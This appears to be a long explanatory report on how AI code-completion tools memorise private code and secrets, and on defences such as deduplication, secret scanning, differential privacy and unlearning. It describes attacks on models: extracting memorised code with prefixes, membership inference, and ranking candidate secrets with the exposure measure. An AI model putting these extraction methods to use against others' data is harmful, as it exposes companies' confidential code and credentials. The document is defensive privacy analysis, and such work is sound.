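Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights to fit the examples it has just processed. In a corpus of ten million repositories, the tea shop's `steep_minutes` function would be a tiny part of the training, and later steps would adjust the weights to fit other people's code. A company that fine-tunes a model on 2,000 files might go through them three times. The model would then be trained on aunt Mo's 11 minutes three times, and training would stop soon afterwards, before much other code could weaken the memorization.

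Salerno and colleagues measured both the new memorisation and the weakening of the old. They fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2 with three passes over 20,000 Java files. The files were public, but they could stand in for code the model hadn't seen because their licences had kept them out of StarCoder2's original corpus, and the collection they came from had already been checked for near-duplicates of that corpus.

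The researchers then gave each model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They also ran this test before fine-tuning, a control that many extraction studies lack.

| Times the passage occurs in the 20,000 files | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 15B model, before | 15B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Twice | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
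| Three times | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than three times | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% figure overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the 15-billion-parameter model could complete 30% of those passages before it. Some were probably predictable Java, and the check for duplicates may have missed some. The increase of about 31 percentage points is the fairer measure.

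The top row may matter most to a company, because a pricing rule or an unusual algorithm often exists in one place. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's rate for such passages by only about five points, but that is still worrying when the whole corpus is confidential. The increase was more than five times as large for passages that occur twice, and companies copy a lot of code between their projects. The 20,000 files came from a collection covering about 10,500 repositories, so a single company's code may well contain more repetition than this test did.

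Much of the repeated text was harmless, since licences and documentation made up 63% of the passages the researchers classified from the group occurring three times. But the 15-billion-parameter model also reproduced 88 of the 223 passages of ordinary program logic in that group (39%) and 64 of the 117 passages of dictionaries and similar data (55%).

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models leak more of their fine-tuning data. Their figures support this only for the most repeated passages, where the leak rate rose by 37 points on the smallest model and 31 on the largest. In the other three groups, the rate rose most on the largest model, so the figures don't support a company choosing a small model to protect rare code.

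A longer prompt helped the attacker considerably. Given 250 tokens instead of 100, the largest model completed 88.8% of the most repeated passages, compared with 41.4% before fine-tuning. A colleague with an old version of a file could supply a prompt that long, but a stranger usually couldn't.

Fine-tuning made the models worse at reproducing their original training corpus. Given 100-token prompts, the largest model completed 45.5% of a sample of duplicated public passages before fine-tuning and 15.5% after. Salerno and colleagues describe this as 30% of the extractable samples becoming unextractable, but it is a fall of 30 percentage points, or about two-thirds of those samples. Nearly all of the drop came in the first pass through the new files. The average BLEU score, which measures near-exact similarity, fell much less, from 0.71 to 0.54, so some of the old code may have survived in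 altered form.

After fine-tuning, the company's private code is therefore the most exposed, and public code is somewhat safer than before.

Newer work finds lower memorisation rates with larger training collections. The four models that Meeus and colleagues tested included StarCoder, which its developers had trained further on 35 billion tokens of Python in about two passes. None of the four had memorised more than 1% of the selected functions near-exactly. The selection and the matching rule also differed from Salerno and colleagues', so corpus size can't explain the whole gap. Even with low rates of near-exact memorisation, a custom model could still reveal a pricing rule in rewritten code.

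### Does LoRA limit what a custom model stores?

GitHub built its custom models with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, while Salerno and colleagues appear to have adjusted all of the weights. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. If W is one of the model's grids of numbers, with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is called the rank. A typical grid in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers in its place, about 0.4% as many.

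Even a small low-rank addition to a model can memorise some of its training text. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, found this in Llama 2 using reports of drugs' side effects rather than source code. Memorisation increased with the rank but levelled off at higher ranks. Adapting the weight matrices that carry information from one token to another contributed more to memorisation than adapting those that determine which tokens the model attends to.

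The study tested medical sentences, and GitHub hasn't published the LoRA rank it used or which weight matrices it adapted, so the results may not apply to GitHub's custom models. The study does show that LoRA alone is not a privacy safeguard. A custom model also has to store something about the customer's code to be worth buying. GitHub advertised suggestions that used a company's internal libraries, and a model can't suggest an internal function's name without having learned it.

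### What membership inference can reveal

An attacker who already has a piece of code may want to know only whether the model trained on it. This is membership inference, and it is easier than extraction because the model doesn't have to write anything out. The usual test relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

P = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 50%, and 5 if it gave every token 20%.

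Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a model trained on a piece of code, because models also predict common code patterns well. Savine describes a better test for a fine-tuned model, which is to compare its perplexity with the base model's. In an invented example, both models give the `average` function a perplexity of 1.1, which doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model trained on it. If `steep_minutes` had a perplexity of 5 on the base model and 1.25 on the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model probably trained on it or on something very similar.

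"Something very similar" is a serious qualification, because fine-tuning on a company's code makes the model better at predicting all code in that company's style, including files it never saw. A careful tester would compare the suspect file with others that the same team wrote after training ended. Cruder tests can be very unreliable, as Niu and colleagues' filter was on CodeParrot.

A positive result can still be useful. It could give a programmer evidence that a vendor trained on code whose licence restricts its reuse. An attacker who found that a company's model was trained on an old, insecure version of a library would have reason to think the company runs that version.

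Membership inference can even recover a secret if there are few possibilities. Suppose a private file contains a four-digit door code. An attacker who could see the model's probabilities could score all 10,000 codes in the same line and rank them. Savine describes a measure of this risk, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

If the true code ranks first among the 10,000 candidates, the exposure is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and the attacker's first guess is right. If it ranks 5,000th, the exposure is 1 bit, which hardly helps the attacker. The method fails for a random 24-character key because there are too many possible keys to score.

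Copilot shows suggestions in the editor without their probabilities, so users can't calculate any of this directly. The risk is greater for a company that runs its own fine-tuned model and lets staff see token probabilities.

### One team's code in another team's editor

Only people inside the customer's organisation could query a custom model, which excluded most attackers. But every managed user whose Copilot Enterprise seat came from that organisation received suggestions from the custom model and could not choose a different one.

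Suppose a tea company keeps its discount rules in a repository that only five people can open. The company trains a custom model on all its repositories, and 400 developers can use it. A website developer who has never opened the restricted repository starts a function called `wholesale_discount`, and the model suggests the real percentages. GitHub's instructions don't describe any step that checks a suggestion against the user's permissions, and it is hard to see how one would work, since the model's weights don't record which repository each number came from.

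Leaving the restricted repository out of the training set may not be enough. Prompts include context from developers' open files, so the five people who can open the discount rules would send parts of those rules to Copilot during normal work. If the owner also allows training on prompts, those parts could be used for training. GitHub warned that internal links or names could enter the training data this way, and advised customers to review and filter what they submitted.

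The custom model also worked on any code its users edited, wherever that code was stored. Even without an attacker, a developer contributing to a public project could have accepted a suggestion based on the employer's private code and published it by accident.

A public model trained on session data is less likely to memorise any one subscriber's code, because that code is a tiny part of the corpus, but millions of strangers can query the model.

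### Weights or open files?

A developer who sees another team's secret in a suggestion may assume the model memorized it when the tool has just read it from a file. Lyu and colleagues' tests of edit suggestions showed that a model readily repeats a secret contained in the request. To check, someone can try the same line in an empty project, on an account that has never opened the original file. If the secret still appears, it probably came from the weights, although the model could have guessed anything less distinctive than a random key.

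The remedies differ as well. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) extends a control that lets administrators of business plans name files that Copilot must not use as context. Excluding files this way can keep the discount rules out of future requests but can't remove them from a model already trained on them.

GitHub trained models on customers' code because it considered searching that code too slow for live completion. Its chat product already searched a company's repositories for relevant passages and added them to the request. A search can in principle check each user's permissions before it returns a file, and an owner can withdraw a file at any time. A fine-tuned model allows neither, so a company that uses one gets faster suggestions but accepts a lasting copy of its code in a form that is hard to inspect.

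### Has anyone extracted private code from a deployed tool?

No public report appears to describe anyone extracting another company's private code from the weights of a deployed completion tool. Salerno and colleagues' results make such a leak plausible for a fine-tuned model, but their experiments used public files and open models, and the prompts were the actual text preceding the code to be extracted.

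The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because an outsider would probably mistake a leaked private function for ordinary generated code. The owner could recognise it, but only if they saw the suggestion. A company that discovered such a leak among its own staff would have little reason to announce it.

A customer in the 2024 beta could have run a fairly conclusive test by putting a function with an invented discount table in a restricted repository and training a custom model on it. A developer on another team could then have typed the function's first line to see whether the model filled in the table. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a test.

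## Which defences keep private data from being memorised?

Vendors can start by cleaning the training corpus, because a model can't memorise data it never trained on. They can remove credentials and personal details, and then repeated code. To protect the private data that remains, they can use a training method that limits how much the model learns from any one example.

### Missed secrets and false alarms

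The simplest scanners search for patterns. A key made of `tea_` and 24 random characters is easy to find this way, and many real services give their keys a fixed prefix, length or checksum. Passwords are harder to find because they rarely have a fixed form. The string `maple-teapot-41` could be a password, a product code or the name of a test, and only the surrounding code shows which it is.

A scanner can miss real secrets or raise false alarms, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a corpus contains 100 secrets and a scanner flags 400 strings, 80 of which are secrets. Its recall, the share of secrets it finds, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is only 20%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

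F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This scanner scores 0.32, and a perfect one would score 1.

*Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) tested patterns on 25,000 cases, of which 437 were real secrets. The patterns scored 0.034, the same as a scanner that flagged every case. A method that added a language model to read the context scored 0.63.

Published scores for secret detectors can be too high because the test data repeats the training data. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) examined SecretBench, a widely used collection of 97,479 candidate secrets from GitHub. For 69% of the candidates, the surrounding code was identical to that of another candidate. They then trained detectors on the part of the collection covering seven programming languages. When they tested only on code without duplicates, the recall of a random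 forest, an older kind of classifier, fell from 86% to 56%. The recall of GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fell only from 98% to 92%, but it still missed about one secret in twelve.

### GitHub's detector of October 2026

GitHub scans repositories for secrets and warns their owners. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a check in which a large language model looks at how a program uses a suspicious string. A string that the program puts into a login header is probably a credential, but a random identifier that the program never sends anywhere probably isn't. The check removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false. Since every alert in the set was false, the figure doesn't measure how many real secrets the check would discard.

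In October 2026 GitHub introduced a much cheaper detector for secrets left in code. According to Pogorelec's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026), the detector first uses patterns to find candidate strings. A small classifier based on the language model ModernBERT then scores each string using the file path, the suspected type of credential, variable names and nearby code. Strings that score above a threshold trigger an alert or block the upload.

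GitHub trained the classifier on customer feedback, examples from repositories and made-up hard cases, such as checksums that look like keys. It did not split examples from the same repository, or with the same candidate string, between the training and test data. This avoids much of the problem that Soltaniani and Ghafari found in SecretBench.

Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub's model for secret detection*, report that the median scan takes 86% less time than with the earlier system, which used a large language model, and that running the model costs over 98% less. They also report an 11.5% rise in "weighted acceptance", which presumably reflects how often developers treat an alert as genuine. None of these figures measures the share of real secrets that the detector misses.

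That share matters because many secrets lack a familiar format. Truffle Security found that GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets, didn't recognise the format of 51.8% of the working credentials in The Stack v3. It measured this before GitHub announced the new classifier, which can find passwords with no fixed format. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) reports that the classifier is in private preview for push protection, so most customers don't have it there yet.

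GitHub presents the classifier as a tool for warning developers, not for cleaning Copilot's training corpus. A similar classifier used on a corpus could have a lower threshold, so that it misses fewer secrets but raises more false alarms. This trade-off makes sense because a false alarm in a corpus removes only one harmless string, while a false alarm shown to a developer interrupts their work.

### Redaction and the StarCoder models

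Once a scanner has found a secret, the vendor can delete the whole file or redact the secret, which means replacing it with a placeholder:

```python
# before
CONTACT = "mabel@harbour-blend.example"
# after
CONTACT = "EMAIL_REMOVED"
```

The model can still learn that programs often store a contact address, but it never sees Mabel's.

BigCode, the open project behind StarCoder, filtered private data out of the training data for SantaCoder in 2023 and later for StarCoder. *PrivCode* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of data that SantaCoder's developers looked for: email addresses, IP addresses, keys, names, usernames and passwords. Nie and colleagues later extracted real keys from StarCoder2, so some had evidently remained in its training data.

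Redaction also works only for data a scanner can recognise. Aunt Mo's 11 minutes and a confidential discount rate both look like ordinary numbers in a table.

### Three ways to define a duplicate

Models memorise repeated code far more readily than unique code, so removing copies from the training data should reduce leaks even when nobody knows which code is sensitive. How much code this removes depends on what counts as a copy.

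Exact deduplication keeps one of each set of identical files. A single changed space is enough to defeat it.

Near-exact deduplication measures overlap. One common measure is the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B, the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the tea shop's file contains 20 different names and values, and a copy changes one steeping time. The two files share 19 items out of 21, so their similarity is about 0.90. Soltaniani and Ghafari required more than 0.8 on this measure, and more than 0.7 on a version that also counts how often each item occurs. The copy would probably meet both thresholds.

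Semantic deduplication looks for code that does similar things, even if the text differs. A model turns each function into a list of numbers called an embedding, and functions that do similar things should get similar embeddings. This could detect the many student solutions to the exercise on sales commissions in Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, which the other two methods would treat as different programs.

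Meeus and colleagues counted both kinds of near-duplicate for the Python functions they had tested on OLMo-3-32B. They defined semantic duplicates as functions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (the maximum is 1) but whose Jaccard similarity was below 0.4.

| What the model reproduced | Average text duplicates | Average semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| The text, near-exactly | 4.76 | 54.66 |
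| Only the behaviour | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

Functions whose text the model copied also had many semantic duplicates, so averages alone don't separate the effects of the two kinds of duplicate. Meeus and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included both counts. Text duplicates strongly predicted copied text, while semantic duplicates had no clear effect. For copied behaviour, semantic duplicates were the better predictor, and text duplicates only just reached statistical significance. This pattern held in all five programming languages.

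This is an association and not a test of deduplication, because the researchers didn't remove the duplicates and retrain the model. The groups in the table also include functions that the earlier version of the model could already write. A function with 83 variants is probably a common exercise or a standard technique, which a competent model might write correctly without having memorised any of the variants. Easy functions could therefore explain some of the link between semantic duplicates and copied behaviour.

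Semantic deduplication could also make a model worse at programming, since it learns to adapt a technique partly by seeing many versions of it. Meeus and colleagues recommend the method but leave the best threshold to future research.

### What survives deduplication

Removing duplicate files still leaves passages that are repeated across different files. Many otherwise different files can begin with the same licence, and several unrelated programs can contain the same database password. Catal and colleagues removed exact and near-exact duplicates from the training data and still found that models were most likely to memorise frequent passages.

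Models can also memorise text that isn't duplicated. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models, and found that they memorised both rare sequences and ones that occurred many times in the training corpus. The duplicated sequences were more vulnerable to being forgotten because training on other text moved the weights in a different direction, which helps explain why models need so many copies to retain them. Deduplication lowers the risk for a company's pricing formula only if the formula appears more than once in the training data.

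### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change what the trained model does. It doesn't require anyone to identify secrets or find copies in the training data.

Let D be a training corpus and D′ the same corpus without one record, such as the tea shop's function. M is the training procedure, which makes random choices, and S is any set of outcomes. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of corpora and every S,

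P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller one gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Under differential privacy, ignoring δ, training on the function can make the model at most e^ε times as likely to suggest 11 minutes for aunt Mo's tea. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 2,981 when ε = 8.

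If a model trained without the function would output the 11 minutes once in a million attempts, a model trained with it would do so at most 2.7 times in a million at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is about 3 in a thousand, which is high enough to worry about if an attacker can repeat the request. The true probability may be far below these limits.

### Clip, add noise, keep count

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing the training algorithm. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers for adjusting every weight so that the model fits that example better. An example that the model predicts poorly, such as a random password, can produce a large gradient and so strongly affect the weights.

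The private version first limits, or clips, each gradient g to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Suppose C is 1.5 and the tea shop's function produces the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. The algorithm multiplies it by 0.3 to get (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. It leaves gradients shorter than 1.5 unchanged.

The algorithm then adds the clipped gradients of a batch of L examples, together with random noise, and divides by L:

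update = (Σ clipped gᵢ + noise) / L

The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C in each entry, so a larger σ gives more privacy but less accurate updates. One function's contribution has a length of at most 1.5, which the noise can hide. When thousands of examples push in the same direction, such as towards closing a bracket, their sum stands out from the noise and the model still learns from it.

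Every update reveals a little about the examples in it, so a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total over all of training to keep it within the chosen ε. The algorithm also picks each batch at random, which reduces how much a step reveals about any given function, because that function usually isn't in the batch.

### A password in eight files

The guarantee covers one record. Let P₀ be the probability of a leak if the corpus doesn't contain a password, P₁ if one record contains it and P₂ if two do. Leaving δ aside again, each added record can multiply the probability by e^ε:

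P₂ ≤ e^ε × P₁ ≤ e^ε × e^ε × P₀ = e^(2ε) × P₀

For k records the factor is e^(kε).

| Records with the password | Largest factor at ε = 1 | Largest factor at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2,981 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.9 million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 6 × 10²⁷ |

At ε = 1, a password that appears in eight files has no better guarantee than a password that appears in one file at ε = 8. At ε = 8, two copies make the guarantee useless against a one-in-a-million guess, because the upper limit on the guess's chance of success exceeds 100%.

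The algorithm has the same weakness, because eight clipped gradients can all push the model towards the same password while the noise stays the same size. Removing duplicate files won't help if the eight files otherwise differ, but a credential scanner might. A developer could also treat all of one company's files as a single record, which protects the repeated password properly but either requires much more noise or leaves the model learning much less from that company.

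### Six code models trained with differential privacy

Catal and colleagues tested differential privacy on code models in December 2025. They collected Python repositories that appeared after September 2024, when the newest of their models came out, so the models couldn't already have trained on them. After filtering, they had 25 popular repositories containing 1,346 files and about 2.6 million tokens. They used 80% for training.

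The six models were CodeLlama-Python (7 and 13 billion parameters), CodeGen-Mono (2 and 6 billion) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 and 6.7 billion). Catal and colleagues fine-tuned each model four times, once normally and once at each ε value of 10, 1 and 0.1. Each run used LoRA and went through the data six times.

They then ran the prefix-suffix test on 3,000 passages, of which 57% were program code, 24% documentation and 18% data structures. They did not count any passage that a model could already complete before fine-tuning.

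Even the loosest setting, ε = 10, sharply reduced memorisation, and the stricter settings added little. The protection in practice was much stronger than the formal guarantee at ε = 10, which is very weak (a factor of about 22,000).

| Type of passage | Approximate reduction in memorisation at ε = 10 |
|---|---|
| Import statements | 100% |
| Licences | 70% |
| Control flow | 20% |

This table suggests that the method protects some types of passage better than others, although Catal and colleagues conclude that it works about equally well for all of them. Control flow (loops and conditions), which made up a quarter of the code passages, got the least protection, and it is where a company's business rules are most likely to be. The licence figure is based on only about 21 passages, so it could easily be too high or too low.

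Under the two stricter settings, memorisation fell in all six models. A statistical test of the drop gave p = 0.031, the lowest value possible for this test with six models.

The same property weakens the study's evidence that differential privacy doesn't reduce code quality. Catal and colleagues gave the models 164 general programming problems and 45 problems based on the training files, and found no significant difference between models trained with and without differential privacy. But the statistical test would also have found no significant difference if five of the six models had got clearly worse and one had improved.

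The scores may also have stayed the same because the privately trained models learned almost nothing from the new repositories. They would then have memorised almost nothing and kept their original programming ability. At ε = 1 and ε = 0.1, all six models had higher perplexity on held-out files than their normally fine-tuned versions, meaning they predicted the code less well. To show that private training is worth doing, the privately trained models would have to beat the original models on the 45 problems, but the study's significance tests compare them only with the normally fine-tuned versions.

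Average training time and energy use rose somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount. LoRA probably helped, because the algorithm calculates a separate gradient for every example, and LoRA keeps those gradients small. The result may not hold for a vendor that trains all the weights of a large model.

Two of the study's settings weaken its formal privacy guarantee. Catal and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training records. Researchers often choose a much smaller value, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy this one. Catal and colleagues also appear to have cut the files into overlapping sequences, so one function could be in several records and be less protected than if it were in only one. They applied differential privacy only during fine-tuning, so it did not protect the code on which the models had originally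 trained.

### Training on invented code

PrivCode avoids some of the loss in quality by using two models. A small model trains on the private code with differential privacy and then generates synthetic code. The system runs this code, discards whatever fails and checks that the rest matches its description. A larger model then trains on the code that passes, without differential privacy. The larger model never trains on the private code directly, and the small model's differential privacy guarantee also covers anything the larger model learns from the synthetic code.

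Liu and colleagues (not the PurpCode group) planted invented secrets in the training data to test whether a model would reproduce them. With differential privacy at ε = 4, none were leaked. Without it, the leakage rate reached 100% in the worst case. This is a more direct test than counting memorised passages, because a model is very unlikely to produce a planted secret by chance.

PrivCode protects only the code the model learns to write and treats the prompt as public. In code completion, the prompt is the start of the function and the comment describing it. If a company's repository is private, that code and comment are private too.

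*PrivCode++* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption. It trains a small model under differential privacy to write code from random numbers instead of real prompts, and a public model then writes a matching instruction for each result. When the researchers planted secrets in both prompts and code, none leaked from PrivCode++, while earlier methods leaked up to 40% in some categories. PrivCode++ also had a success rate on completion tasks up to 19.3 percentage points higher than other methods that protect both prompts and code.

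Both systems still count each sequence as a separate record, so a password that appears in eight files remains a problem. The same effect helps a company that wants suggestions based on its own libraries, because the name of an internal function used in hundreds of files should survive the noise, while a discount rate that occurs once should not.

### Other changes to training

Some newer work aims to reduce memorisation without the noise that differential privacy adds. *TRAP* (2026) compares fine-tuning choices, including training length, learning rate and dataset size, to find which make models memorise sensitive details. It uses student essays, invented job applications and medical case reports. Code is more repetitive than any of these, so the best settings for code may differ.

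Stopping training early is the simplest option. Catal and colleagues followed one CodeLlama model through six passes over its training data. The model memorised some passages and later forgot them, but the set of memorised passages became more stable as training went on. A company could stop after one or two passes if the suggestions were already good enough, though the study didn't test this as a defence.

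For code, *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) changes the training objective by adding an information bottleneck, which penalises a model for keeping more detail about its input than the task needs. The paper found that base models had already memorised much of the data developers commonly use for fine-tuning, so the method is meant to make fine-tuned models better at new problems. A model that solves new problems better could still reproduce a password it saw in training, so the method would need a test with planted secrets before anyone relied on it for privacy.

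## What helps once a model has memorised something?

Cleaning the training data doesn't help someone whose password is already in a model that people use. The vendor could delete the password from the data and retrain the model, but retraining a large model can take hundreds of GPU-days. It takes fewer resources to adjust the existing model so that it stops producing the password, block the password before it reaches the editor, or cancel the password.

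### Lowering the probability of a secret

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen training data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the next token in a file less likely instead of more likely.

Suppose the file contains `db_password = "maple-teapot-41"`. Gradient ascent on the whole line suppresses the password, but also the harmless code in front of it, which appears in countless programs. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Scrub It Out!*, developed a method called CodeEraser that treats the two separately. A scanner marks the secret s, and everything around it is the context c. Training then lowers

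L = log P(s) − γ × log P(c) + λ × K

The first term falls as the secret becomes less likely, and the second falls as the surrounding code becomes more likely. K keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones on a set of harmless code and pushes them away from the original ones on the secret. γ and λ (0.5 and 0.1 here) set the balance.

Chu and colleagues tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each model they collected 10,000 samples whose email addresses, IP addresses or keys it could predict almost perfectly, and then erased 32 at a time. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

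| Version | Tokens of the secrets predicted correctly | HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 61.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 40.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 16.6% | 48.5% |
| CodeEraser | 8.5% | 61.7% |

CodeEraser took about 25 minutes for the 32 samples and left the model's programming ability intact. It did less well on CodeParrot, which lost about 11% of its original score.

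Chu and colleagues' test of whether a model has forgotten a secret is too lenient for random keys. A secret counts as forgotten once the share of its tokens that the model predicts is no higher than the model's average on code it never saw. That average is between 41% and 54%, because ordinary code is full of predictable brackets and keywords. A model that had never seen a random key should predict almost none of it. One of the CodeGen models passed while still predicting 45% of the secrets' tokens.

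Erasing memorised data at scale is harder. Programming ability held up when CodeEraser erased up to 128 samples at once, but declined noticeably at 256 and 512. The scanner had flagged 939,665 files in CodeParrot's training corpus, about 18% of the total. Someone also has to identify what to erase, and the scanner recognises only certain patterns.

### Giving the model something else to write

Gradient ascent trains a model to avoid certain output without training it on what to write instead. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tested four existing unlearning methods on CodeLlama-7B. The methods scored about 90% for forgetting but reduced the model's programming ability by more than 60%. Some of the resulting models produced refusals instead of code, and others produced strings of line breaks.

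Their own method, PROD, gives the model a new set of probabilities to aim for. In this invented example, the model is about to write the first token of the password:

| Next token | Original | Secret removed | Unlikely tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `maple` | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| `password` | 6% | 60% | 67% |
| `secret` | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| `qx` | 1% | 10% | 0% |

PROD sets the secret token's probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Because this also raises the probability of nonsense tokens such as `qx`, it then keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 80%. The model trains towards the resulting distribution, so it learns to write a plausible placeholder.

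To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 100 code files until it had memorised them, then applied each unlearning method. When they supplied the beginning of a file the model was meant to forget, PROD's continuations had a BLEU similarity of about 0.05 to the original, while every other method scored above 0.3. This test suits code completion because the tool always sends the model the preceding code. They also excluded any model that had lost more than 40% of its programming performance, so that a method couldn't succeed just by damaging the model's ability to write code.

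Meeus and colleagues compared ways of suppressing 275 Python functions that OLMo-3-32B had memorised, 65 as text and 210 only as behaviour. One method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is a gentler form of gradient ascent. For each function it lowers

(2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old and p_new are the function's probabilities before and after the change. At first, NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the push drops to about 18% of its initial strength once the function is ten billion times less likely. That sounds extreme, but an average function here has 198 tokens, so lowering each token's probability by 11% is enough. Gradient ascent never eases off, which is one reason it can wreck a model.

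Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also gives the model a preferred alternative to the memorised function. Meeus and colleagues tried three sources for it.

| Method | Preferred alternative | Utility left |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | About 75% |
| DPO | What an earlier version of the model wrote | About 75% |
| DPO | A different completion from the same model | About 80% |
| DPO | A rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Over 90% |

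The rewrites had to behave differently from the original, since a function that calculates the same commission rates in new code would still leak them. (The paper's main text calls the rewrites functionally equivalent, but the checks in its appendix required the opposite.)

The first three figures were measured after memorisation had fallen to roughly the earlier version's level. Meeus and colleagues say only that the rewrites reduced memorisation "meaningfully", so part of the rewrites' advantage may come from removing less memorisation. The earlier version scores 65% on this scale, so NPO lost about 70% of the improvement from the later training. However, a third of the score measures agreement with the original model's completions. A model that wrote different but equally good code would lose points there, so the drop overstates the damage to code quality.

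### Forgetting people who never existed

*Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (Gu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that personal details are easy to erase. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 500 people and turned questions about them into unfinished functions. They applied gradient ascent to most of the questions and combined it with ordinary training on programming problems. On the remaining questions, CodeLlama-7B's leak rate fell from 28.6% to 5.6%, and the model still solved 68.8% of the programming problems, down from 69.3%.

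But Gu and colleagues describe no step in which the models were first trained on these invented people. Without one, the models would have had nothing about them to forget. The original "leaks" were presumably guesses or details copied from the request, since the evaluators counted any sensitive information in the output. After unlearning, the models more often returned an empty variable, a placeholder or a statement that the value was unknown. This change is useful, but it resembles the result of refusal training more than the erasure of memorised data.

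On CodeLlama-7B, unlearning also reduced leaks of details nobody asked for, such as a phone number in answer to a question about a password, from about 12.6% of the test questions to 3.6%. Gu and colleagues warn that unlearned models become more likely to reveal such details, but it was their share of all leaks that rose, from 44% to 65%, because total leaks fell faster.

### Gone, or only harder to elicit?

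A model may stop producing a password while its weights still hold enough to recover it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes between suppressing output, weakening internal traces and removing the information completely. It concludes that most gradient-based methods only suppress output. CodeEraser, PROD and NPO are all gradient-based.

Researchers have several ways to look for what remains:

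| Test | What the tester does | Who could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Requests many completions instead of one | Any user |
| Partial text | Supplies the beginning of the forgotten passage | Any user who has it |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely | Anyone who has the weights |
| Relearning | Trains the model briefly on related data | Anyone who can fine-tune it |
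| Probing | Trains a simple classifier to find the data in the model's activations | Anyone who has the weights |

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses repeated sampling because a model whose most likely answer passes may still, on another attempt, give the answer it was meant to forget.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.48. If weights are then rounded to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method designed for efficient unlearning and tests it after reducing each weight to 4 bits. A score for word-for-word memorisation of news articles rose from 1.10 to 5.79, which is still low, while the score for books barely changed. Copilot users can't quantise its model, but a vendor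 might do so to speed up suggestions, and should therefore test the quantised version that users will receive.

Relearning tests need careful design because any model can learn a text by training on it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, trains on related material that excludes the tested questions and answers. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains directly on the forgotten text and uses a model retrained without that text as the baseline. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the text quickly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining.

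None of these four test results comes from code models. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Meeus and colleagues report a quantisation or relearning test, though the latter list relearning as future work. The published results for code therefore show that unlearning makes data harder to elicit. This is enough to stop many ordinary leaks, but it doesn't justify telling someone their data is gone.

### Copilot's check for public code

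An output filter screens what the model generates without changing its weights. A filter for credentials can match known formats, and it doesn't need to check whether a key is real, because developers shouldn't paste even an invented key into a program. Like the scanners that clean a training corpus, it will miss many passwords.

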